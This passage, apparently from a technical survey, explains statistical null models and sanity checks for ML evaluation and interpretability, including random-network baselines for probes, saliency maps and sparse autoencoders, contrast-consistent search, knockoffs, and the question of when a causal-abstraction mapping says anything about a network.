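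Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout as a remedy in 2015. The analyst never sees the held-out data and can only submit questions, such as how accurate a model is. A program calculates the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold and stops after a set number of disagreements. The random guesses above would score close to 50% on both sets, so the program would return only training scores and the majority vote would gain nothing.

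In practice, ordinary reuse of test sets has done less harm than this example might suggest. In 2019, Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the random-label study, and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the models kept nearly the same ranking, and the better models had an even larger lead than on the old test set. If the improvements had come from overfitting through years of reuse, the newest models should have lost most of their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Researchers also don't usually build models by combining test scores as in the example, and many of their models make similar mistakes, so the effective number of candidates is smaller than the number of submissions.

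### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Companies can also report their test scores selectively. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking people to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

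If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. With a standard error of 10 rating points, the winner would gain about 20 points by luck. The versions probably did differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer would also have brought some real improvement. Scoring the winner only on votes cast after it was chosen would remove the gain from luck.

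New votes would not correct for unequal access to the Arena's data. The study estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, and that even a limited amount of extra Arena data could improve results by up to 112% on a test drawn from similar questions. A company that trains on these data can learn what Arena voters tend to ask and prefer. Its advantage would persist in new votes from the same people, so a test of whether the model had improved more generally would need different questions and judges.

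## Reading concepts out of untrained neural networks

The random-label experiment measured how much a network can memorize, but not what a trained network has learned. Interpretability researchers study this by examining the network's activations. Their methods can identify, for example, which part of a photograph the network responded to, or which layer distinguishes nouns from verbs. To check such a method, researchers can run it on a network with random weights. That network has learned nothing, so anything the method finds there comes from the input, the network's architecture or the method itself.

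Looking for concepts in an untrained network is like scanning a dead fish for brain activity, hence the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In the paper's simplest example, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews into a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Some of the activity inside it correlated with whether the review was favourable, at p < 0.05. They expect that a correction for multiple comparisons would remove these weak correlations, as it removed the apparently active voxels in the salmon scan. Strong, real correlations inside a random network are a harder problem because no correction removes them.

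### Pictures that ignore the network

An early version of the test dealt with saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to a network's answer. The simplest map shows the gradient, or how much the network's score for an answer such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation does the same calculation but discards negative values as it works back through the layers.

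Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomized the weights of a network trained on ImageNet in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. The gradient maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Such a map can't be used to find a fault in a network, because it would look much the same whatever the network had learned.

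Two other popular methods still produced maps showing the outline of a bird after much of the network was randomized, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is noise. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures. A viewer who sees the outline may wrongly assume that the network found the bird.

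Adebayo and colleagues also borrowed the random-label experiment. They trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks fitted over 95% of the labels, then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of normally trained networks. Even with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the choice of images affects whether a method passes the sanity check. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight that object. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed.

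### Probes and random tags

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model's layers then update these numbers using the surrounding tokens, and the updated numbers are called activations. Researchers can train a small model, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the activations. If the probe succeeds, they may conclude that the network represents parts of speech. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, so it could have learned to identify parts of speech itself.

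In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested whether probes trained on the language model ELMo were reading out what ELMo had learned or memorizing the answers themselves. They gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag in every sentence, so "cat" might always be a verb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They call this a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

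| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained only 0.1 points over the linear one on real tags but was much better at memorizing. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, it scored 92.3% on the real answers and 93.0% on random ones. If the activations identify the word, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

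Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may give higher accuracy only because its activations make it easier to tell which word is present.

Control tasks have drawn several objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that they don't resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always gets the same tag in a control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorizes a random tag for every word needs many bits, so it scores poorly even if it is accurate.

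A control task can also contradict a comparison with random networks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method in which the language model itself names the tag. The method scored about 94% on real tags and 74% on random ones, making it the least selective of those tested, although the comparison with random networks had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random tags can only come from the probe.

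### Information that was already in the input

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Even a random network's activations may encode it, because the property may already be in the text.

Suppose a token's embedding is the vector x, and a random layer multiplies it by an invertible matrix W. A linear probe on the embedding calculates a score v·x, where v holds the probe's weights. A probe on the layer's output can calculate the same score by using the weights (W⁻¹)ᵀv, which undo the multiplication. A linear probe can therefore read anything from the layer's output that it could read from the embedding. Real layers also contain steps such as ReLU, which lose some of this information but preserve much of it.

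For example, favourable film reviews often contain words like "wonderful", and unfavourable ones words like "awful". If a random network gives each word a consistent vector, the average vector for a review still reflects which words it contains, and a probe can learn to weight them to predict the review's sentiment. The result is statistically sound, since the probe works on new reviews and its accuracy stays significant after any correction for multiple testing, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

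### A p-value from random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record a score, T, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights and repeat the whole procedure on each one, including the training of a new probe.
3. Count the copies that score at least T, and calculate

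p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least T) / (B + 1).

Adding the ones counts the trained network as a member of the group. If the trained network were no different from the copies, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest p-value the test can give, 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

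The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each. For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and averaged BERT's activations over each sentence. Probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, though the trained network's advantage tended to grow in the later layers.

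For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than the random copies, and this advantage was much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always chose the most common tag. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so recognizing the word is often enough to tag it correctly.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time the copies kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them had random weights. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced it to about 0.38, while the trained layers did somewhat better. By the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the copies. The network had learned something about geography, but much of what the probe found was already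 in the embeddings.

The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. A linear probe on averaged activations does well if it can tell which words are present, so training the network can add little to the probe's accuracy on this task. A harder task would use sentences such as "Anna thanked Ben" and "Ben thanked Anna", which contain the same words and differ only in who thanked whom.

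Testing every layer also brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. With 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of about 0.0042, but the lowest possible p-value with 100 copies is about 0.0099. A layer that scores higher than every copy can pass only if there are at least 239 copies.

### Concepts without labels

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a concept first. Sparse autoencoders search for concepts without being given any. They are meant to solve the problem that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, known as superposition, is that the network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions by rewriting each activation vector x as

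x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The vectors d₁ to dₘ form a learned dictionary, often with tens of thousands of entries. An encoder calculates the strengths z₁ to zₘ from x, and b is a constant vector. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction and keeps most of the strengths at zero, through either a penalty on their total or a limit on how many can be nonzero at once. Each entry, together with its strength, is called a latent.

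Nobody can inspect so many latents by hand, so researchers usually have a language model read passages that activate a latent and write a description, such as "terms related to measurements". They then prompt a model again to test whether the description predicts where the latent is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with four alternatives:

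- the same model at the start of its training, with its original random weights;
- a model with new random weights throughout, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- a model with new random weights everywhere except in the trained embeddings and output weights;
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared.

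In the noise control, a word gets a different vector each time it appears, so a latent has nothing consistent to respond to.

The researchers sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, wrote descriptions of the latents and then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones where the latent was active. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

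In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Other common measures, such as reconstruction accuracy, were also broadly similar for trained and random models. The descriptions were often correct in the random models too. A latent that is active only on the word "river" is easy to describe, and even an untrained network gives "river" a consistent vector.

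### What the scores missed

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to contain more abstract features, so they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. Their measure was the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the latent's activity on token i. It is zero for a latent active only on "river" and three bits for one equally active on eight tokens.

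In trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, which is consistent with latents that respond to ideas instead of particular words. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The description scores had not shown this difference. But entropy can't replace those scores, because it was also high in the noise control, where the latents had no describable meaning. A latent is a better candidate for an abstract concept if it responds to many tokens and also has an accurate description.

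The overlap is not universal. Random networks did clearly worse in two earlier studies, one of single-layer language models and the other of models trained on chess games. Heap and colleagues also found lower description scores for random versions of their smaller models. They suggest that language suits random networks because its concepts are already sparse. A rare word appears in few sentences, while a useful idea in chess, such as a fork, may not correspond to anything rare in the record of moves.

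Random networks may preserve this sparse structure. If an input is a sparse sum of dictionary entries, x = Dz, a random layer turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sparse sum, with the same coefficients z and a new dictionary WD. Random networks may also create sparse structure. In experiments with artificial data, the output of a small random network was fairly sparse even when the input was plain noise. Heap and colleagues do not settle which effect matters more. They claim that average description scores are not evidence that autoencoders find something extra in trained models, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra.

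### Autoencoders with random parts

A network can also be fully trained while the dictionary used to describe it is partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents each on Google's Gemma 2 2B. In one version they fixed the dictionary vectors at random values and trained only the encoder. In another they fixed the encoder at random values and trained only the dictionary vectors. A third version let the dictionary vectors change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The paper's main scores are as follows.

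| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test changes latents so that the model says, for example, that Paris is in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

These baselines are less random than they sound. The closest matches for reconstruction and editing come from the version whose dictionary vectors could move. This version can learn a lot, because a vector that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it within the limit. With the dictionary fully fixed, the share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. With the encoder fixed, only about 30% of latents had a description score above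 0.7. These three measures therefore detect learning, but a small gap between two scores is hard to interpret.

The exception is predicting a concept from one latent, where a fixed random dictionary matched the trained one at 0.70 in one setting. For each concept, such as a profession or a programming language, the test uses the latent that best separates positive examples from negative ones. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will separate the examples fairly well by chance. This is the same problem as picking the best of many useless predictors, except that a partly trained autoencoder also has some useful ones.

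Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary matches the features that generated the data. The researchers present this as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

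Two other papers give reasons to doubt that each latent is a fixed part of the network. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that autoencoders with different random starting weights can learn different features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that rare latents active in a sentence stayed active in a paraphrase only 50% to 65% of the time, depending mostly on how many latents could be active at once.

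### Searching for what a model knows

A language model may output a false statement, for instance by repeating a common misconception, even when its activations contain the correct answer. Researchers would like to read that answer directly from the activations. They can't simply train a probe on labelled facts, because the labels reflect what people believe rather than what the model represents as true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is meant to find the answer without labels.

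CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe gives each text a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training minimizes

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero if the probe confidently rejects at least one answer. The hope was that few features of a model's activations other than knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

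*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both conditions perfectly. For example, the property could be "the question has an even number of letters", with p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the number is even and the reverse when it is odd. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the total penalty is zero. There are 2^1000 ways to assign yes or no to 1,000 questions, and all of them score equally well. A real probe can't produce all of these assignments, so its form and training determine which it finds.

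In practice, CCS tended to find whichever feature was most prominent. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of a set of film review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They then ran CCS and two simpler methods on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The simpler methods separated Banana from Shed instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

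A more realistic version inserted the opinion of a character named Alice, again at random, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the affected examples, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

Held-out data would not expose this mistake, because the probe will separate new prompts just as well if they also end in "Banana" or "Shed". The pattern is real but has nothing to do with knowledge. The conditions can't single out the right pattern, which is a failure of identifiability.

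The researchers planted these distractions, so the experiments show that the methods can fail but not how often they do. With ordinary prompts, the methods classified the reviews well. But the consistency conditions contributed little to that success, because a standard method that looks only for the largest source of variation did about 97% to 98% as well as CCS in the original tests.

### Knockoffs

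Searching an autoencoder's 32,768 latents for a link with sentiment is an ordinary multiple comparisons problem. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial counterpart to a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but is generated without using the labels.

The procedure fits a single model that predicts sentiment from all the latents and all their knockoffs. For each latent, it calculates

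W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|.

A useless latent is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W above t. The analyst chooses the smallest threshold t at which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t)

is no more than the target rate.

Enkhbayar analyzed 4,096 film-review sentences with Pythia-70M, kept the 512 most active latents and set a target of 10%. The method selected 129 of them. By the formula, at most 11 latents can have scored as far below zero as the selected ones scored above it. Choosing the 512 by activity did not bias the test, because that step ignored the labels. The result doesn't cover the other 32,256 latents.

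The guarantee depends on how closely the knockoffs match the latents, and here the match is doubtful. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a bell-curve model, but many latents are zero most of the time, and one of the selected latents was active in only about 5% of cases. A knockoff drawn from a bell curve is almost never exactly zero, so even a useless latent may not be interchangeable with its knockoff, and the true rate of false discoveries could be above 10%.

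The paper's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal is also too strong. The method may have missed weak effects, or latents whose information is also in other latents.

Knockoffs also can't detect the problem that Heap and colleagues found, because they test whether a latent is related to a label, and a latent can be related to a label even in an untrained network. For example, a latent in a random network that is active on the word "awful" really is associated with bad reviews, so it should pass.

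### Choosing a null model

Each of these null models removes something different, so it supports a different conclusion.

| Null model | What beating it supports |
|---|---|
| A random tag for each word | The probe did more than memorize words |
| Labels shuffled among examples | The activations are related to the labels |
| Random weights throughout | Training made a difference somewhere |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The trained layers add to the embeddings |
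| A new random vector for every token | The descriptions reflect consistent activity |
| An autoencoder with random parts | Training the whole autoencoder made a difference |
| A knockoff for each latent | The latent is related to the label beyond what the others explain |

The place-name probe shows why the choice of baseline matters. The embeddings learned geography during training, so the trained model's advantage over a fully random network would include all of that knowledge. The researchers kept the trained embeddings in the baseline, so their comparison measured only what the layers added. Both comparisons are valid, but a paper that reported only the first could give the impression that the model works out locations as it reads.

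One study may need several null models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it reach the answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position a single random label, which measured how well a probe could do from position alone. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone did not explain their performance.

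*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not require exploratory work to pass such tests, since the purpose of that work is to suggest hypotheses. This is reasonable as long as researchers say they were exploring. Someone who browses thousands of latents and publishes the most striking one still needs to test it on fresh text and against a suitable null model before claiming that the network learned the concept it appears to represent.

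Even if a probe did better on the trained network than on every random copy, that would not prove that the network uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's answers change as predicted. Those experiments also need null models, because a dictionary held close to random values did as well as a trained one in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test.

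## Matching any algorithm to any system

Researchers who change a network's activations often want to show that the network runs a particular algorithm. They need a translation between the activations and the algorithm's steps, and they usually have to search for one. If the search allows any translation, it can succeed for almost any algorithm. Philosophers found the same problem decades earlier when they asked whether a rock runs an algorithm.

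### Putnam's rock

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. In the appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to its surroundings, implements every finite automaton. According to the philosopher Oron Shagrir, the system only has to satisfy minimal conditions. Putnam was attacking functionalism, the view that having a mind means running the right computation. If his argument is correct, a rock runs that computation too, so running it can't be what distinguishes things with minds from rocks.

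Heat, light and gravity keep changing a rock slightly, so Putnam assumes that its exact physical state never repeats. The labels r₁ to r₆ stand for its states in six successive minutes. Two machines each have states A and B. One switches state at every step, and the other goes from A to B and stays there.

| Minute | Rock's state | Label, switching machine | Label, stopping machine |
|---|---|---|---|
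| 1 | r₁ | A | A |
| 2 | r₂ | B | B |
| 3 | r₃ | A | B |
| 4 | r₄ | B | B |
| 5 | r₅ | A | B |
| 6 | r₆ | B | B |

For the switching machine, "A" means "r₁, r₃ or r₅". With that definition, the rock alternates between A and B at every step. There are 64 ways to label six states with two letters, one for each possible sequence, so a search for a match always succeeds. Specifying the labels takes six bits, as many as writing down the six steps, so using the rock doesn't shorten the description.

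The problem is older than computers. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we learn from physics only the structure of the world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what those things or relations are. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this is almost no knowledge at all, and Russell accepted the objection. Suppose Ann is the parent of Bob and Cy, and Bob is the parent of Di and Ed. If we number any five pebbles and define a relation that holds from 1 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 2 to 5, it has the same structure as the family. There are about a million possible relations among five pebbles (2²⁰), and the family's structure is always among them. So if we learn that some relation with this structure exists, we learn only that there are enough pebbles.

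### Chalmers's reply

One answer to Newman is to specify which relations count. For computation, the philosopher David Chalmers chose causal relations, proposing in *On implementing a computation* (1994) that a system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), he argues that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation.

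A mapping has to hold for states that did not occur as well as for those that did. For example, a lamp switches between on and off when someone presses a button. If the button was pressed in minutes 1 and 3, the labels on a rock can reproduce that history. But the lamp would also have switched if someone had pressed the button in minute 2. The rock's labels don't cover that case, because they apply only to the six states the rock passed through.

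This requirement is not enough by itself. Chalmers points out that a system with a clock and a dial can meet it for any automaton that takes no input. The dial's setting stands for the automaton's starting state, and the clock's reading stands for the number of steps taken. Someone can label each combination of setting and reading with the state the automaton would have reached.

Chalmers therefore also requires states to have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of values, like the bits in a computer's memory. Each value must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rule specifies. Twenty bits have about a million possible states, and the rule must hold from every one. An ordinary rock doesn't have 20 parts that interact this way.

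Another reply is that the computation is done in writing the labels. To label a rock with the steps of a long division, someone has to do the division first. A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, replaces the rock with the whole numbers and matches each number to one step of a computation. This works just as well as the rock, but it only lists the steps. The post adds that not every mapping is like this. Computer scientists often translate one problem into another without solving either, and translating can be far easier than solving.

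Some philosophers reject the appeal to states that never occur. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) argues for a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through as it runs a program. That may be enough for an argument about consciousness, if what a mind experiences depends only on what actually happens in it. Explaining a machine takes more, because an explanation should also cover what the machine would have done with a different input.

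### Swapping values inside a network

Researchers can rerun a neural network with some activations changed to see what would have happened. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change inside the network.

One simple task takes four bits, x₁ to x₄, as input. The answer is yes if x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, or if neither equality holds, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm uses two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether x₁ equals x₂, and B₂ records whether x₃ equals x₄. The algorithm answers yes if B₁ and B₂ agree.

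Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small hand-built network for this task. Its first layer has four units, which calculate ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). If the first pair matches, the first two units are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the other two. The later layers calculate

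ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)),

which is 0 for yes and 0.01 for no.

To test whether the first two units play the role of B₁, a researcher can use an interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run into another. The base input is 1, 1, 0, 1. Its first pair matches and its second differs, so the answer is no. In the source input, 0, 1, 0, 0, the first pair differs, so the first two units are 0 and 1. Copying those two values into the base run makes p and q both 1, and the network's answer changes to yes. Setting B₁ to "differ" while B₂ stays at "differ" also changes the algorithm's answer to yes. If the network and the algorithm agree for every base and source input, the units pass the test.

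Trained networks are rarely this tidy. One unit might hold (u + v)/√2 and another (u − v)/√2, where u and v are the variables of interest. Copying either unit then disturbs both variables. Adding the two units and dividing by √2 recovers u, and this is part of a rotation of the activations. An alignment map, φ, does this job in general. It is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The test then has four steps:

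1. Apply φ to the activations from the base run and the source run.
2. Copy the coordinates for one variable from the source into the base.
3. Apply the inverse, φ⁻¹, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation.
4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two agree. Distributed alignment search trains φ to make them agree, then measures the accuracy on held-out data. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on a version of the equality task, a rotation was enough to reveal the algorithm, although no grouping of individual units had worked.

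### Why an unrestricted map always works

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if φ can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends, as with texts or digital images.
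- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
- Every answer can be reached from every layer, because some setting of the activations makes the network clearly prefer it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

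The swaps use only values that real inputs, or earlier swaps, can produce. The proof works through the network layer by layer, but one layer and one variable are enough to show the idea. If the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, φ can map the activations for input k to the coordinates (k, k), with the first coordinate standing for B₁. Since that coordinate identifies the whole input, a lookup table can convert it into the value of B₁.

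Now swap B₁ from input 8 into input 5. The result is (8, 5), which no input produces by itself, so the designer of φ⁻¹ is still free to choose where to send it. They run the algorithm on input 5 with B₁ taken from input 8, then send (8, 5) to unused activations that make the network give the same answer. Such activations exist by the third assumption. The list of inputs can't use them all up, because a small enough change to the activations doesn't alter a clear preference.

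For 1,000 inputs there are 999,000 such swaps. If each has a yes-or-no answer, there are 2^999,000 possible sets of answers, and φ can encode any of them. This is Putnam's rock argument, with labels that also cover the hypothetical cases. The network's state records which input it received, and φ supplies the answers.

The hand-built network shows why the second assumption matters. Its first layer keeps only the differences within each pair, so it gives the same activations for 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 1. An algorithm with a variable for whether x₁ equals x₃ needs to tell these inputs apart, and it fails to match the network because no map can restore the lost information. Real networks may lose information too, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly lose none at the start of training if their calculations are exact.

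### A perfect score for untrained models

The theorem doesn't imply that anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one, comparing three kinds. The simplest used the units as they are, and the next allowed rotations and reflections. The most flexible were RevNets, neural networks that can be run exactly in reverse.

They began with a small three-layer network trained on the equality task, with lists of four numbers in place of bits. Conclusions about where the network makes the two comparisons depended on the kind of map used. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the comparisons happen early. With a RevNet, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. When they gave the network random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy, on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

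The second task used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. A prompt such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" should continue with "Anna". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a RevNet on the middle layer, untrained models of every size scored 100%. Only the two larger models ever learned the task. The two smaller ones scored somewhat lower after training than they had with random weights.

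The theorem doesn't explain these scores, because it assumes that the network solves the task, and the untrained models don't. The scores also don't make the algorithm a true abstraction of the models. Without a swap, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out, and an untrained model gives an answer that has nothing to do with the names. The 100% can therefore only describe runs with a swap, in which φ⁻¹ can map the activations to values that produce the right answer. Anyone who reports such a score should also report how often the model is right without a swap, as Sutter and colleagues do.

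They also followed the largest model through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet map gave nearly perfect accuracy from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later. Linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. Linear maps therefore seem to be the better instrument, although they too may supply part of the solution, since they sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

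### Illusions with linear maps

A linear map has too few adjustable numbers to store an arbitrary set of answers. A rotation of 16 units, for instance, has only 120. But a linear map can still connect unrelated parts of a network.

In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described one way this happens. Suppose a layer has two units, p and q. The value of p is −1 or 1 depending on the input, but later layers ignore it. The value of q is always 0, but later layers would change the answer if it rose to 1. A researcher runs the model on a base input and replaces the part of the layer's activations that lies along the diagonal between p and q with the same part from a source input. If the base activations are (−1, 0) and the source activations are (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The answer changes as if the layer had passed on the information in p, though in normal operation it never does.

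Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this isn't necessarily a fault. A network may store a real variable in a direction that lies partly along one that later layers don't use. Swapping that variable would then also change activity along the unused direction, so such a change doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem doesn't depend on ignored or inactive directions. It considers a rule English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A language model has directions that separate men from women and others that control whether the next verb is singular or plural. A parasite feature links two such unrelated directions, and the link exists only in the alignment map.

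The algebra is short. When a linear map swaps one coordinate from a source activation hₛ into a base activation h_b, the result is

h_b + ⟨r, hₛ − h_b⟩ w.

The angle brackets denote a dot product, which measures how far the two activations differ along the direction r. The swap then moves the base by that amount along w. A rotation requires r and w to be the same direction, but other invertible linear maps require only that ⟨r, w⟩ = 1.

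Suppose men are at −1 along a gender direction g and women at 1, and the verb becomes plural if the activations move at least 3 units along a number direction n, at right angles to g. Let r = g and w = g + 2n. Swapping a woman into a sentence about a man moves the activations 2 × 2 = 4 units along n, so "is" becomes "are". Swapping two women who differ by 0.1 along g produces a shift of only 0.2, so the verb doesn't change. A rotation can't amplify the difference this way, and could produce a shift of at most 1 here, half the distance between men and women. The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists if the groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within them, and proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

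The researchers tested this with rotations and with a slightly larger class of maps, which rotate the activations and then apply a linear map to two of the new coordinates. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation multiplied the odds of the false rule's verb by about 8, and the best map from the larger class multiplied them by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the best map of each kind multiplied them by about 12. The rule in this example is easy to recognize as false, because without a swap the model continues both sentences with "is".

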